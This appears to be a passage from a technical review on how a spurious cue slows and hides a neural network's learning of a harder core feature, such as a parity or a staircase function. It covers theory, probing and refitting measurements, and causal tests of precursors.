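One of the paper's two explanations for this threshold is that the cue's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain agreement rate. The formulas for the gaps do not support this for parities of very different sizes. With a four-bit cue, a ten-bit core feature and 21 inputs, the gaps are equal at $q \approx 0.52$, far below 0.8. The slowdown factor is a better candidate, since it removes about a third of the gradient at $q = 0.8$ and nearly all of it at 0.99. The paper's other explanation, that cue neurons become harder to unlearn at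 high $q$, may also contribute.

The factor by which a cue reduces the core gradient does not depend on how simple the cue is. But a simpler cue delays the core feature more, because the network learns the cue sooner and the core gradient drops earlier. In the experiments, even cues nearly as complex as the core feature delayed it noticeably.

The proof assumes the network has already split into one part that computes the cue exactly at its optimum and another that outputs almost nothing. It does not show that training produces this split, but Qiu and colleagues did see neurons specialise this way. Most cue neurons kept their weight on the cue bits while other neurons gradually learned the core bits.

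They also give a reason why cue neurons do not switch. If a neuron's core weights are too small to affect whether it is active, the product of the other nine core bits averages to zero either way, so the gradient on each core weight is zero. Learned cue neurons therefore use up part of the network, and a very small network may have too few neurons left to learn the core feature.

### How much growth the loss can hide

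So far the core feature has contributed nothing to the output. Once it does, the loss falls well before accuracy changes, as in the earlier example with a fixed cue margin. In real training the cue margin would shrink as the model comes to rely on the core feature. If the cue margin always takes the value that minimizes the loss for the current core margin, the minority predictions flip when the two margins are equal, which for $q = 0.9$ is when both are 1.42. This flip comes earlier than with a fixed cue margin, but the loss still falls by almost two thirds, from 0.325 to 0.121, before accuracy changes.

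A flat loss therefore requires a core margin close to zero. Near the cue-only optimum, the loss falls by $2q(1-q)$ per unit of core margin, which is 0.18 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.02 at $q = 0.99$. The measured loss also varies between batches because the number of minority examples varies. At $q = 0.9$ and the batch size of 64 that Qiu and colleagues used, this variation is typically about 0.08. A core margin of 0.5 lowers the loss by about the same amount, so the drop would be hard to spot in a single batch.

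Averaging over 10,000 examples, the size of one epoch in the experiments, shrinks the variation to about 0.007, which makes a core margin of roughly 0.1 visible. At $q = 0.99$, the same average would reveal the core feature only at a margin of about 0.8. A stronger cue thus slows the core feature's growth and also makes that growth harder to detect from the loss.

The cue slows the core feature's growth less as that feature contributes more to the output. Qiu and colleagues compare the push on the core margin with and without a cue, letting the cue margin adjust. At $q = 0.9$, their formula gives a push with the cue that is 0.36 times the push without it when the core margin is zero, 0.48 times when the margin is 1 and 0.55 times when it is 2.

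The cue does not disappear, however. They write that its optimal margin tends to zero as the core margin grows without limit, but minimising their loss gives a limit of half the original cue margin. At $q = 0.9$, this limit is 1.10. This strengthens their conclusion that a network keeps the cue after learning the core feature, since even an ideal adjustment would only halve the cue's margin.

### A proof for XOR with a single-bit cue

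The slowdown factor describes one moment in training, but LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a complete run on an easier problem. The label is the XOR of two bits, $-x_1x_2$, so the core feature is a parity of size two. The cue is a single bit, $x_3$, and the other $d-3$ bits are noise. They train both layers of a ReLU network together on fresh batches with the logistic loss. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that, without a cue, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

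The new theorem shows that a strong enough cue prevents the network from learning XOR in the time it would take without the cue. By the end of that time, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. The proof assumes that the minority share $1-q$ is far below $1/\log d$, the starting weights are very small, and the batches are somewhat larger than $d$.

Training goes through three phases:

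- **Phase Ia** is very short. A neuron can help the network use the cue only if its weight on $x_3$ has the same sign as its output weight. Where the signs differ, the gradient pushes the cue weight through zero until they match.
- **Phase Ib** lasts about $\log\log d$ divided by the learning rate. The cue weights grow exponentially, because each step adds an amount proportional to the current weight. By the end, the network's answers match the cue on almost every input.
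- **Phase II** takes up most of the run. The cue keeps growing but slows down, and the core feature stays small.

The core feature is small in Phases Ib and II for different reasons. In Phase Ib, it is small because its growth starts more slowly than the cue's, not because anything suppresses it. Both features' weights grow in proportion to their size, but the constant part of each step, which gets the growth started, is smaller for the core feature by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100.

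In Phase II the cue holds the core feature back. The network's margin is now about $+\bar\gamma$ on majority examples and $-\bar\gamma$ on minority examples, and the cue weights grow at a relative rate proportional to

$$q - \phi(\bar\gamma),$$

which is the difference $A-B$ again, with $m = \bar\gamma$. Growth would stop at $\bar\gamma = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the cue-only optimum. The upper bound on the core feature's growth contains the factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so it tightens as the network becomes more confident. Over the whole phase, the core weights grow by no more than a power of $\log d$.

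The condition on the minority share comes from this phase. The proof follows the margin until it reaches about $\log\log d$, where the majority error has fallen to about $1/\log d$. If the minority share is far smaller than that, majority examples still dominate the gradient at that point and the cue is still growing. The value of $1/\log d$ is 0.22 for 100 inputs and 0.07 for a million, but the theorem only requires the share to be "far below" it, which gives no usable threshold.

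The theorem also shows only that the core feature has not caught up by a certain time, so it might still catch up later. "Suppressed" here means that the core weights grow little, but they need not shrink.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, prove a similar result for the early stage in a small convolutional network. Each input consists of patches: one contains the core feature with strength $\beta_c$, one the cue with strength $\beta_s$, and the rest noise. The alignment $x$ of a filter with either feature grows as

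$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,K x^2,$$

where $K$ is at least $\beta_s^3(2q-1)$ for the cue and at most $\beta_c^3$ for the core feature, up to logarithmic factors. If the cue's value is larger, the network learns the cue while the core alignment stays near its initial size.

Because of the square, the cue alignment grows much faster than the core alignment. Suppose the cue is twice as strong as the core feature, $q = 0.95$, and both alignments start equal. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, the cue's coefficient is at least 7.2 times the core's. By the time the cue alignment has risen sharply, the core alignment has grown by at most 16%. Deng and colleagues point out that the core alignment's updates are never zero. A measurement of the weights could in principle detect this growth, although a probe with a few per cent of noise might miss it.

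### When the minority is large enough for the core feature to catch up

LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations outside the range of their theorem, with 100 inputs, ten neurons and several minority shares. The core feature did emerge at larger minority shares. The cue weights first rose exponentially and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500. Neurons with a large core weight had a small cue weight and vice versa, and the number of core neurons increased with the minority share. In a wider network with 50 neurons, the minority margin started negative but eventually became positive, so the network classified both groups perfectly. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

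To explain it, they reduce the network to one representative neuron. Let $u$ be its weight in the core direction, $v$ its weight on the cue and $a$ its output weight, all taken as positive. Time $\tau$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The simplified equations are

$$\frac{du}{d\tau} = a^2 (A+B)\,u, \qquad \frac{dv}{d\tau} = a\,(A-B), \qquad a = v,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the majority and minority errors as before, now computed from margins $a(v+u)$ and $a(v-u)$ in favour of the cue's answer.

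Without a core signal, the cue margin $v^2$ settles at $\gamma^\star = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A small core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2q(1-q)\,\gamma^\star.$$

It reaches the size of the cue weight, at which point the minority predictions flip, after a time of

$$\tau^\star = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^\star}/u_0\right)}{R},$$

where $u_0$ is its starting size. This crossing time neglects the effect of the growing core weight on the margins, which matters only shortly before the crossing.

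With a minority share of 0.1 and $u_0 = 0.01$, the rate is 0.395 and the crossing happens after about 12.6 time units. The simulations use a learning rate of 0.05, so this is about 250 steps after the cue has settled. With a minority share of 0.01, the crossing takes about 59 time units, or 1,180 steps.

The table follows the run with a minority share of 0.1, still ignoring the feedback on the margins.

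| Time | Core weight $u$ | Core margin $au$ | Loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.322 | 90% |
| 3.2 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.316 | 90% |
| 6.3 | 0.122 | 0.180 | 0.294 | 90% |
| 9.5 | 0.425 | 0.630 | 0.227 | 90% |
| 12.6 | 1.482 | 2.197 | 0.080 | about to rise |

Halfway to the crossing, the core weight has grown to twelve times its initial size, but the loss has fallen by less than a tenth. Exponential growth is enough to produce a long plateau that ends suddenly.

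According to the formula, reducing the minority share from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the core feature grow about 4.3 times more slowly, whereas the factor $4q(1-q)$ implies about 9 times. The errors are the same in both results ($A+B = 2q(1-q)$). The difference comes from the assumption $a = v$, which ties the output weight to the cue. A stronger cue then comes with a larger output weight, which partly offsets the smaller errors.

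The same assumption makes the formula useless for weak cues. As the minority share approaches 0.5, the cue weight settles near zero, which pushes the output weight toward zero too, so the predicted growth rate falls to zero. But a network without a useful cue learns XOR more easily. The predicted rate peaks at a minority share of about 0.18, and its decline beyond that point comes from the simplifying assumption. The formula describes a single idealised neuron, so whether it can forecast a real crossing is a separate question.

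In the simplified model, the core feature grows while the cue stays exactly at its equilibrium, and this growth later pushes the cue weight down. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that in the simulations the cue overshoots its equilibrium and then shrinks, which could give the core feature room to grow. Both effects may occur in a real network, but a shrinking cue isn't necessary for the core feature to emerge.

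### A cue that is never wrong

If the cue agrees with the label on every training example, there are no minority examples and $B$ is zero. The remaining gradient on the core feature comes from majority examples that the network is still unsure about, and it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. When the cue margin is 2.2, the core gradient is 0.2 times its value in training without a cue. This ratio falls to 0.02 at a margin of 4.6 and below 0.0001 at a margin of 10.

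The cue margin has no equilibrium in this case. In a simple model where the margin grows at speed $A$, it rises as the logarithm of training time, and $A$ is inversely proportional to training time. The total push on the core feature therefore also grows logarithmically, so training from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 adds about as much as the first 1,000 steps did. The core feature may still grow a little, but fitting the data doesn't require it, because the network can make the loss arbitrarily small with the cue alone.

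Researchers described this effect before they studied hidden progress. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for it and treats the case where frequent features reduce the gradient available to rarer ones, which the network then learns more slowly.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) use two classes of points in the plane to illustrate how an easy cue can keep a network from using a harder feature. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two nearly identical arrangements of the points. In the first, no straight line separated the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the second, a slight shift of the points allowed a straight line to separate the classes by a narrow margin. The network trained on this arrangement used only the horizontal coordinate, and neither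 longer training nor the usual forms of regularisation changed this.

By their formal definition, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger reduces the trained network's response to $j$. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a linearised network trained with weight decay. Such a network can only change how it weights the features it starts with, so the theorem does not cover a parity that forms gradually in the hidden units.

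They also tested the explanation by changing the loss to penalise large outputs instead of large weights, which stops the network from becoming very confident through the dominant feature. The network then responded less to the dominant feature and more to the other one, and it learned a curved boundary in the separable arrangement too. This would be expected if the cue blocks learning of the core feature by reducing the error that drives it.

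*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found a more extreme version. In its data, several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity, measured by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs. In an image dataset, for example, every picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Randomising the simplest feature across the examples reduced the networks to guessing, while randomising all the complex ones barely changed their outputs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of features and proved that networks with one hidden layer have this bias.

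The randomisation test measures only outputs. It shows that the complex features did not affect the answers, but the hidden units could still have contained some information about those features.

One of Shah and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the slowdown factor. They also made the simple feature uninformative on a tenth of the examples, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and the networks still relied on it exclusively. A cue-only network should have an error of about one half on those examples, which leaves about a tenth of the original core gradient, so the core feature should still grow slowly. The networks may have memorised the ambiguous training examples, which would remove the errors on them without using the complex features.

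### When to expect hidden growth

Hidden growth is most likely when the training data are fresh or plentiful, the network has spare neurons, and the cue is wrong on more than a few per cent of the examples. At $q = 0.9$, the core feature keeps about a third of its gradient during the plateau, so it should be growing if the network could learn it in reasonable time without the cue.

At $q = 0.99$ the theory still predicts growth, but about 25 times more slowly. A training run of the usual length may then end on the plateau, before the core feature has grown enough to change any answers. The slowdown multiplies a training time that may already be long, so the same $q$ can be harmless for a two-bit core feature but make a ten-bit one impractical to learn.

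A limited training set hinders learning of the core feature more than the formula suggests. When Qiu and colleagues trained on fixed sets of 20,000 parity examples, many runs with a strong cue learned little of the core feature, although comparable runs on fresh data succeeded. This is probably because such a set contains only about 200 minority examples at $q = 0.99$. Once the network has memorised them and stopped making errors on them, $B$ vanishes as it does for a perfect cue.

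Real image data can behave the same way. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Qiu and colleagues report that networks trained on it from random weights fail to learn the birds' features at all. Networks pretrained on other images do much better, but they often contain most of the core feature from the start, so their success is poor evidence that the feature grew during the plateau.

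## Which measurements reveal the hard feature during the plateau?

At $q = 0.9$, theory predicts that the core feature keeps growing during the shortcut plateau, at about a third of its usual speed. Accuracy stays flat during the plateau and cannot confirm this, so researchers examine the hidden units' weights, the network's numerical output, or what a newly fitted last layer can extract from the hidden units. These measures detect the core feature at different stages of its growth.

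### Weights on the core inputs

The most direct measure is how much of a hidden unit's weight lies on the core bits. For unit $i$ with weights $w_{ij}$ and a set $C$ of core bits, one can compute the share

$$a_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}.$$

Even before training, units place some of their weight on the core bits. With ten core bits among 50 inputs and uniformly random weights, that share averages 0.2, and the highest of 100 units reaches about a third by chance. With 20 inputs, the average is 0.5. It is also better to look at units individually than to average them, because if ten of 100 units go from 0.2 to 0.9, the average rises only to 0.27.

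The share can rise when a unit has found only nine of the ten core bits, but a high share doesn't mean the network can compute the product of all ten. The construction in Qiu and colleagues' proofs needs eleven units with evenly spaced thresholds to compute a ten-bit parity, and it is guaranteed to work if every relevant weight is within 5% of a common value. Units may therefore put most of their weight on the core bits well before any last layer could combine their outputs into the core feature.

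Computing the share requires knowing which bits are core, and the share is only meaningful in the layer that receives the inputs directly. Weight movement since initialisation can be measured without knowing the core bits, but it doesn't distinguish the core feature from the cue.

### The output and the group margins

To estimate the output's Fourier coefficient at the core bits, one runs the network on random strings and averages the product of its output and the core feature. The strings must be uniformly random because, on the training distribution, a network that uses only the cue already has a correlation of 0.8 with the core feature.

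Applied to the network's answers, this gives the core correlation, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one and so stays at zero throughout the plateau. Applied to the real-valued output, it gives $g$, the strength of the core feature's contribution. (Restricted and excluded loss, two measures from research on grokking, also separate out Fourier components.)

The same number can be read off the margins. Let $M_{\text{maj}}$ and $M_{\text{min}}$ be the average margins on the majority and the minority group. Uniformly random strings fall into the two groups equally often, so

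$$\frac{M_{\text{maj}} + M_{\text{min}}}{2} = \hat h(\text{core}), \qquad \frac{M_{\text{maj}} - M_{\text{min}}}{2} = \hat h(\text{cue}).$$

If the cue contributes 2.2 to the margin and the core feature contributes 1, the margin is 3.2 when they agree and −1.2 when they conflict. Half the sum of these margins is 1, the core feature's contribution. This method also works for images, where we can't write down a Fourier coefficient, as long as the cue is labelled.

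The minority margin alone can mislead. If the cue's contribution shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, the minority margin rises from −2.2 to −1.5 even if the core feature contributes nothing. The majority margin falls by the same amount, so half the sum of the two margins stays at zero. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly argues that a single score per training example cannot measure the strength of both the cue and the core feature.

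With 20 input bits there are about a million possible strings, so one can compute the output on all of them and obtain every Fourier coefficient. The core feature would then show up even if nobody knew which bits to look for. With 50 input bits there are about $10^{15}$ strings, too many to enumerate, so one has to know the relevant bits in advance.

### Refitting the last layer

The decoded core correlation comes from a probe, a new last layer fitted to the frozen hidden units. At the end of every epoch, Qiu and colleagues fit a logistic regression to predict the core feature on up to 2,000 group-balanced examples and test it on up to 2,000 others. They fit a second regression to predict the cue, which gives the decoded cue correlation.

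Without a balanced sample, the new layer would learn to use the cue again. Choosing the sample requires knowing the cue but not the form of the core feature, since the label gives that feature's value.

The decoded correlation measures how cleanly the hidden units separate the core feature, not how strongly that feature affects the output. Suppose the hidden units contain the feature with strength 0.1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05. A new last layer can discard the cue and amplify the rest, which gives a decoded correlation of about 0.95. But the original network, with $g = 0.1$ and a cue contribution of 2.2, misclassifies nearly every minority example.

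| Measure | What one must know | When it responds | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight share on core bits | The core bits | When units begin to favour core bits | Is above zero by chance, and can be high before the units can form the product |
| Core correlation of the answers | Label and cue | When answers change | Stays at zero during the whole plateau |
| Core coefficient of the output, or half the sum of the group margins | Label and cue | When the core feature enters the output | Misses structure that the last layer ignores or cancels |
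| Decoded core correlation | Label and cue | When a linear readout can extract the feature | May reflect the starting weights or the probe |

In practice, people may not know that there is a cue. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case with prediction depth, a measure that Baldock and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is computed by classifying each input by its nearest neighbours at every layer and recording the layer after which the classification no longer changes. An easy cue causes many inputs to reach their final classification in the early layers, and Murali and colleagues could see this within two epochs in their experiments.

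In one dataset, each image combined an easy handwritten digit with a harder picture of clothing. The network reached 99.95% accuracy on ordinary validation images but only 50.75% when the researchers blanked out the digit. Prediction depth can help detect a shortcut like this one, but it does not measure whether the network is also making progress on the core feature.

### What the curves show for parity

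In the main parity experiment of Qiu and colleagues, with a four-bit cue, a ten-bit core feature and $q = 0.9$, the correlation between the network's answers and the cue spiked early, when their correlation with the core feature had not yet risen. Refitting the last layer consistently improved the core correlation, most of all early in training. The core correlation was thus higher after refitting than in the network's original answers, as hidden progress would predict. Qiu and colleagues show this lead as a gap between two curves but do not give its length in epochs. Repeated runs also varied considerably when the cue was both complex and highly reliable, so the usual length of the lead cannot be reliably estimated from a single pair of curves.

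The decoded cue correlation stayed high at $q = 0.9$ even after the network had learned the core feature, but at $q$ around 0.6 it declined as the core feature grew.

The network splits into cue neurons and core neurons. Plots of individual neurons show that the core neurons came from those whose cue weights had not spiked at the start of training. In a four-layer network trained on staircase functions, the split continued through the layers, with each type of neuron taking input mainly from neurons of the same type in the layer below.

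This split explains why refitting works. In the parity network, the average last-layer weight of core neurons was 1.6 times that of cue neurons before refitting and 57 times after refitting on balanced data. Refitting on the original training distribution raised the ratio only to 3.6. The layer refitted on balanced data therefore mostly suppresses cue neurons and uses core neurons that already exist. Researchers would need to ablate those neurons to show that the later change in behaviour depends on them.

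The evidence for a similar split in image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once for the bird and once for the background, and counted the neurons that received substantial weight. They found 135 for the bird, 72 for the background and six for both. However, random draws of 135 and 72 neurons from the 1,622 that were active before refitting would also share about six. For CelebA, a dataset of faces, the observed overlap was 12 and the expected overlap was about 14. The small overlaps are therefore not evidence of specialisation by themselves.

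*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also questions whether cue neurons are as stable in image networks. It sorts neurons in a network trained on coloured digits by whether they respond more to the digit or the colour, and rejects the assumption of a stable cue subnetwork. In a fully connected network trained with a high learning rate, large updates reset a neuron's growing use of the cue. The paper attributes these updates to errors on minority examples. Labelling neurons only once, at the end of training, could therefore misrepresent the plateau.

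### Why staircase functions hide less

In a second experiment, both features were staircase functions, with seven bits for the cue and 14 for the core feature. A staircase function of $d$ bits is +1 if

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d \ge 0$$

and −1 otherwise. On random strings the terms of this sum are independent of one another, so the function is a majority vote among them. With 14 terms, each has a correlation of about 0.21 with the result. The first term is the single bit $x_1$, so a network that has found only this bit already has a usable part of the core feature. A parity offers no such starting point.

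The network learned both staircases at the same time, each from its short terms to its long ones. The core feature improved the network's answers as it formed, so there was little hidden progress for decoding to reveal. The timing of learning also varied much less between runs than it did for parities.

The core correlation here can be above zero even if the network has learned nothing. Ties count as +1, so with an even number of terms about 60% of random strings have the label +1, and a network that always answered +1 would have a core correlation of 0.21.

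Several methods for removing shortcuts stop training early and treat the examples that the network gets wrong as the minority group. On a clean shortcut plateau, those examples are the minority group, and the approach worked on parities. On harder staircase data, the overlap between the guessed and true minority groups (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) never reached 0.5. Early in training on this data, the network makes mistakes for reasons other than following the cue.

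Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more representative of real data than parities, because real features also have easier parts. If so, long stretches of hidden progress may be less common in practice than the parity results suggest. However, they found that popular image benchmarks behave like parities, and argue that this is because the benchmarks' cues are unusually easy.

One of these benchmarks joins a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST. At $q = 0.9$, its curves resembled those for parity. However, CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 photographs of these two classes, and the core correlation stayed well below 0.9, so the behavioural curve for images has no clear endpoint from which to measure a lead. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the digit with a harder cue, the phases were no longer clearly separated.

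### Core features in image networks

Researchers decoded unused features from networks before anyone studied hidden progress on parities. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to recognise shape, texture or colour and decoded all three from the hidden layers. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured one of them, and the other was sometimes harder to decode than before training.

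Another experiment was close to the running example. Its inputs had 32 bits, with an easy feature in one half and an XOR of two bits in the other. The XOR matched the label on 90% of examples, so it was not quite a core feature. The network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label on 80% of examples.

This experiment found no hidden knowledge of the XOR. Probes could decode the XOR reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was using it. More powerful probes, with 64 hidden units and 2,048 training examples, did little better. The network itself was trained on only 256 examples, so memorisation may again have kept the hard feature from growing.

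Single input bits could be decoded with about 80% accuracy even when the feature built from them was useless for the task. Decoding the core bits from the hidden units is therefore no evidence that the network has computed their product.

Hermann and Lampinen also warn against comparing networks by the overall similarity of their internal activity. A network trained to report both features had activity much like that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. Such a comparison could therefore miss a hard feature that a network is learning while it still relies on a shortcut.

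Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reported more optimistic results in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks from random weights on images that joined a handwritten digit, the cue, to a harder picture, the core feature. When the cue was right on 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting the last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as training a network without the cue. When the cue was always right, the original networks misclassified every image in at least one minority group. Their hidden units still contained the core feature when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but much less of it when it was a car or truck.

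The same paper uses a small network trained on coloured digits to show how much a network's answers can differ from what its hidden units encode. The numbers are accuracies on the worst-scoring group.

| Agreement between colour and digit class | Original network | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.90 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0% | 80.4% |
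| 1.00 | 0% | 77.3% |

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to six datasets, including chest X-rays, satellite images and text. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. After refitting the last layer, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. No special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after refitting. These methods had mainly changed how the last layer weighted the features, not which features the network contained.

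Both papers measured networks after training, so they show that a network can contain a core feature it barely uses, but not when that feature appeared. Most of their networks had also been pretrained on other images.

*Deep Attention Reweighting*, published in 2026, suggests that refitting only the last layer can also miss information. Its method keeps the trained network frozen but relearns the pooling step, which combines features from different parts of the image before the last layer, and the paper reports gains from this. A low decoded correlation may therefore mean that pooling lost the core feature even though the network had learned it.

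### Could the probe or the starting network explain the result?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can succeed even if the network didn't learn the feature during the plateau. The feature may have been readable from the start, it may have come from pretraining or from learning the cue, or the probe may have learned it by itself. If probe accuracy rises from one epoch to the next while the probe setup and amount of data stay the same, the probe alone can't explain the improvement. The other explanations need separate controls.

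Probing **an untrained network** gives the baseline for random weights. Hermann and Lampinen used this control throughout, and the baseline was often high. In one dataset, the probes were more than 60% accurate at identifying which of 23 letters an image showed, compared with 4.3% by chance. In another, they identified colour perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues do not describe such a control for their parity curves, but a calculation suggests that the baseline is close to zero. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, so linear readouts of 100 hidden units and a constant can reproduce at most 101 of them. There are 184,756 ten-bit parities of 20 inputs, so the best linear readout can explain at most about 0.05% of the variance of any one of them, on average over random starting weights. For a two-bit parity the same bound is 53%, which rules out very little. Logistic regression thresholds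 its readout, so the bound does not strictly apply and the control is still worth running. But the bound makes random weights an unlikely explanation for a high decoded correlation with a ten-bit parity.

**A pretrained network without further training** separates old knowledge from new. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of three kinds of network, with these results for the worst group:

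| Training of the hidden layers | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet photographs only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Training on Waterbirds added only 4.2 points beyond ImageNet pretraining. The CelebA result without pretraining looks like better evidence of learning. However, colour can be easy to decode even from an untrained network, and the table doesn't include a baseline with random weights.

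**A network trained on the cue alone** tests whether learning the cue also produces units useful for the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only on the digit that served as the cue, then decoded the other half of the image. Accuracy was 92.5% when that half was another digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Networks trained on full images did better on all three when the cue predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time. With a perfect cue, only networks trained on the digit pair clearly beat the control, at 99% against 92%. High decoded accuracy under a perfect cue can therefore be weak evidence that a network learned the core feature from the full images. The results with imperfect cues are the best evidence from images that networks learn the core feature while relying on a cue, because the networks started from random weights and the control rules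 out transfer from the cue.

**Control tasks** test whether the probe itself is doing the learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give each word a fixed random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The usual summary is selectivity, which Barez and colleagues describe as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

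The random-label control can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This small gap made the probe look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe, since the network's representations may also contribute.

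The control labels should also preserve any shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's hidden states help solve a task when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In the running example, the equivalent control shuffles the core labels only among strings with the same cue value.

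If every bit string gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new strings, so the control scores zero however capable the probe is. A product of ten noise bits is a better control because it is exactly as complex as the core feature but unrelated to the task.

Using a simple probe limits what the probe can learn for itself. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when labelling parts of speech. Testing on new examples also helps, because even a linear probe can fit noise in its training data. With 100 hidden units and 2,000 training examples, it would reach a correlation of about 0.18 with random labels on those examples, and about zero on new ones.

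Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained all layers from scratch on the balanced data, which gives an idea of how much a network can learn from those data alone. Worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. The Waterbirds probe clearly relied on features the network already had. On CelebA, a full network can learn a good deal about hair colour from the balanced data alone, although a linear probe could not use those data in the same way.

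### Measuring the core feature in the running example

For 50 inputs, a four-bit cue, a ten-bit core feature and $q = 0.9$, the measurement could go as follows.

1. Save a copy of the network before training and after every epoch. Draw 2,000 uniformly random strings for fitting and 10,000 others for testing. Such strings balance the two groups automatically.
2. Confirm the plateau. Majority accuracy should be near 100% and minority accuracy near 0%.
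3. Measure the core feature in the output. For each test string, flip one core bit, take half the difference between the original and the new output, and multiply it by the original value of the core feature. The average is $g$. The flip leaves the cue unchanged, so the cue's contribution cancels and adds little noise.
4. Refit the last layer on the 2,000 strings and compute the decoded core correlation on the 10,000. Its standard error is about 0.01 when the true value is zero.
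5. Repeat step 4 on the untrained copy and on a network trained from the same starting weights to predict only the cue. Then repeat it on the original network with a product of ten noise bits as the target. Treat the core feature as present only if its decoded correlation exceeds all three controls by at least 0.05.
6. Compute each hidden unit's weight share on the core bits and compare it with the same unit's share before training. If only these shares have risen, the network is collecting core bits but cannot yet combine them. If the decoded correlation has risen while $g$ is still near zero, the hidden units contain the core feature but the output does not use it.
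7. Repeat everything from several sets of starting weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 runs per setting when they measured how long networks took to learn the core feature.

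## Does the hidden growth cause the later change?

A quantity can rise during a plateau without helping to end it. In a sparse-parity run, for example, batch noise moves the weights on irrelevant bits while accuracy is flat. This movement precedes the jump in accuracy in every run, but undoing it would not delay the jump. The weights on the relevant bits also move during the plateau, and the network needs those weights to compute the parity. Plotted against training time, either movement could look like an early sign of the jump.

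### Telling a precursor from a cause

A precursor is anything that reliably rises before the network's answers change. It is also a cause if altering only the precursor affects when or whether the answers change. Researchers have to intervene in the network to test this, because observation can't show whether a precursor is a cause. The new answers may depend on a feature that was ready long before the change, while some slower part of the network determined when the change happened.

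| Intervention | If the growth sets the timing | If the network needs the feature but another part is slower | If the growth is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the feature during the plateau | Change comes earlier | Little difference | No difference |
| Reset it during the plateau | Change comes later | No difference if it regrows in time | No difference |
| Fix it at its final value from the start | Plateau shrinks or disappears | Plateau stays | Plateau stays |
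| Remove it after training | Performance drops | Performance drops | No difference |

Removing a feature after training is the easiest of these experiments because it needs only the finished network. It can rule out the possibility that the feature is just a by-product, but it cannot show that the feature's growth determined when the later change happened.

### Removing features from finished transformers

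Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, ran removal experiments on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on ten problems with known algorithms, including binary addition, binary multiplication, breadth-first search in a graph, and the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. They did 18,544 training runs, none of which went through its data more than once. In six of the ten tasks, the best loss for a given amount of computation barely improved over a wide range of computation and then fell quickly. Single training runs showed the same pattern.

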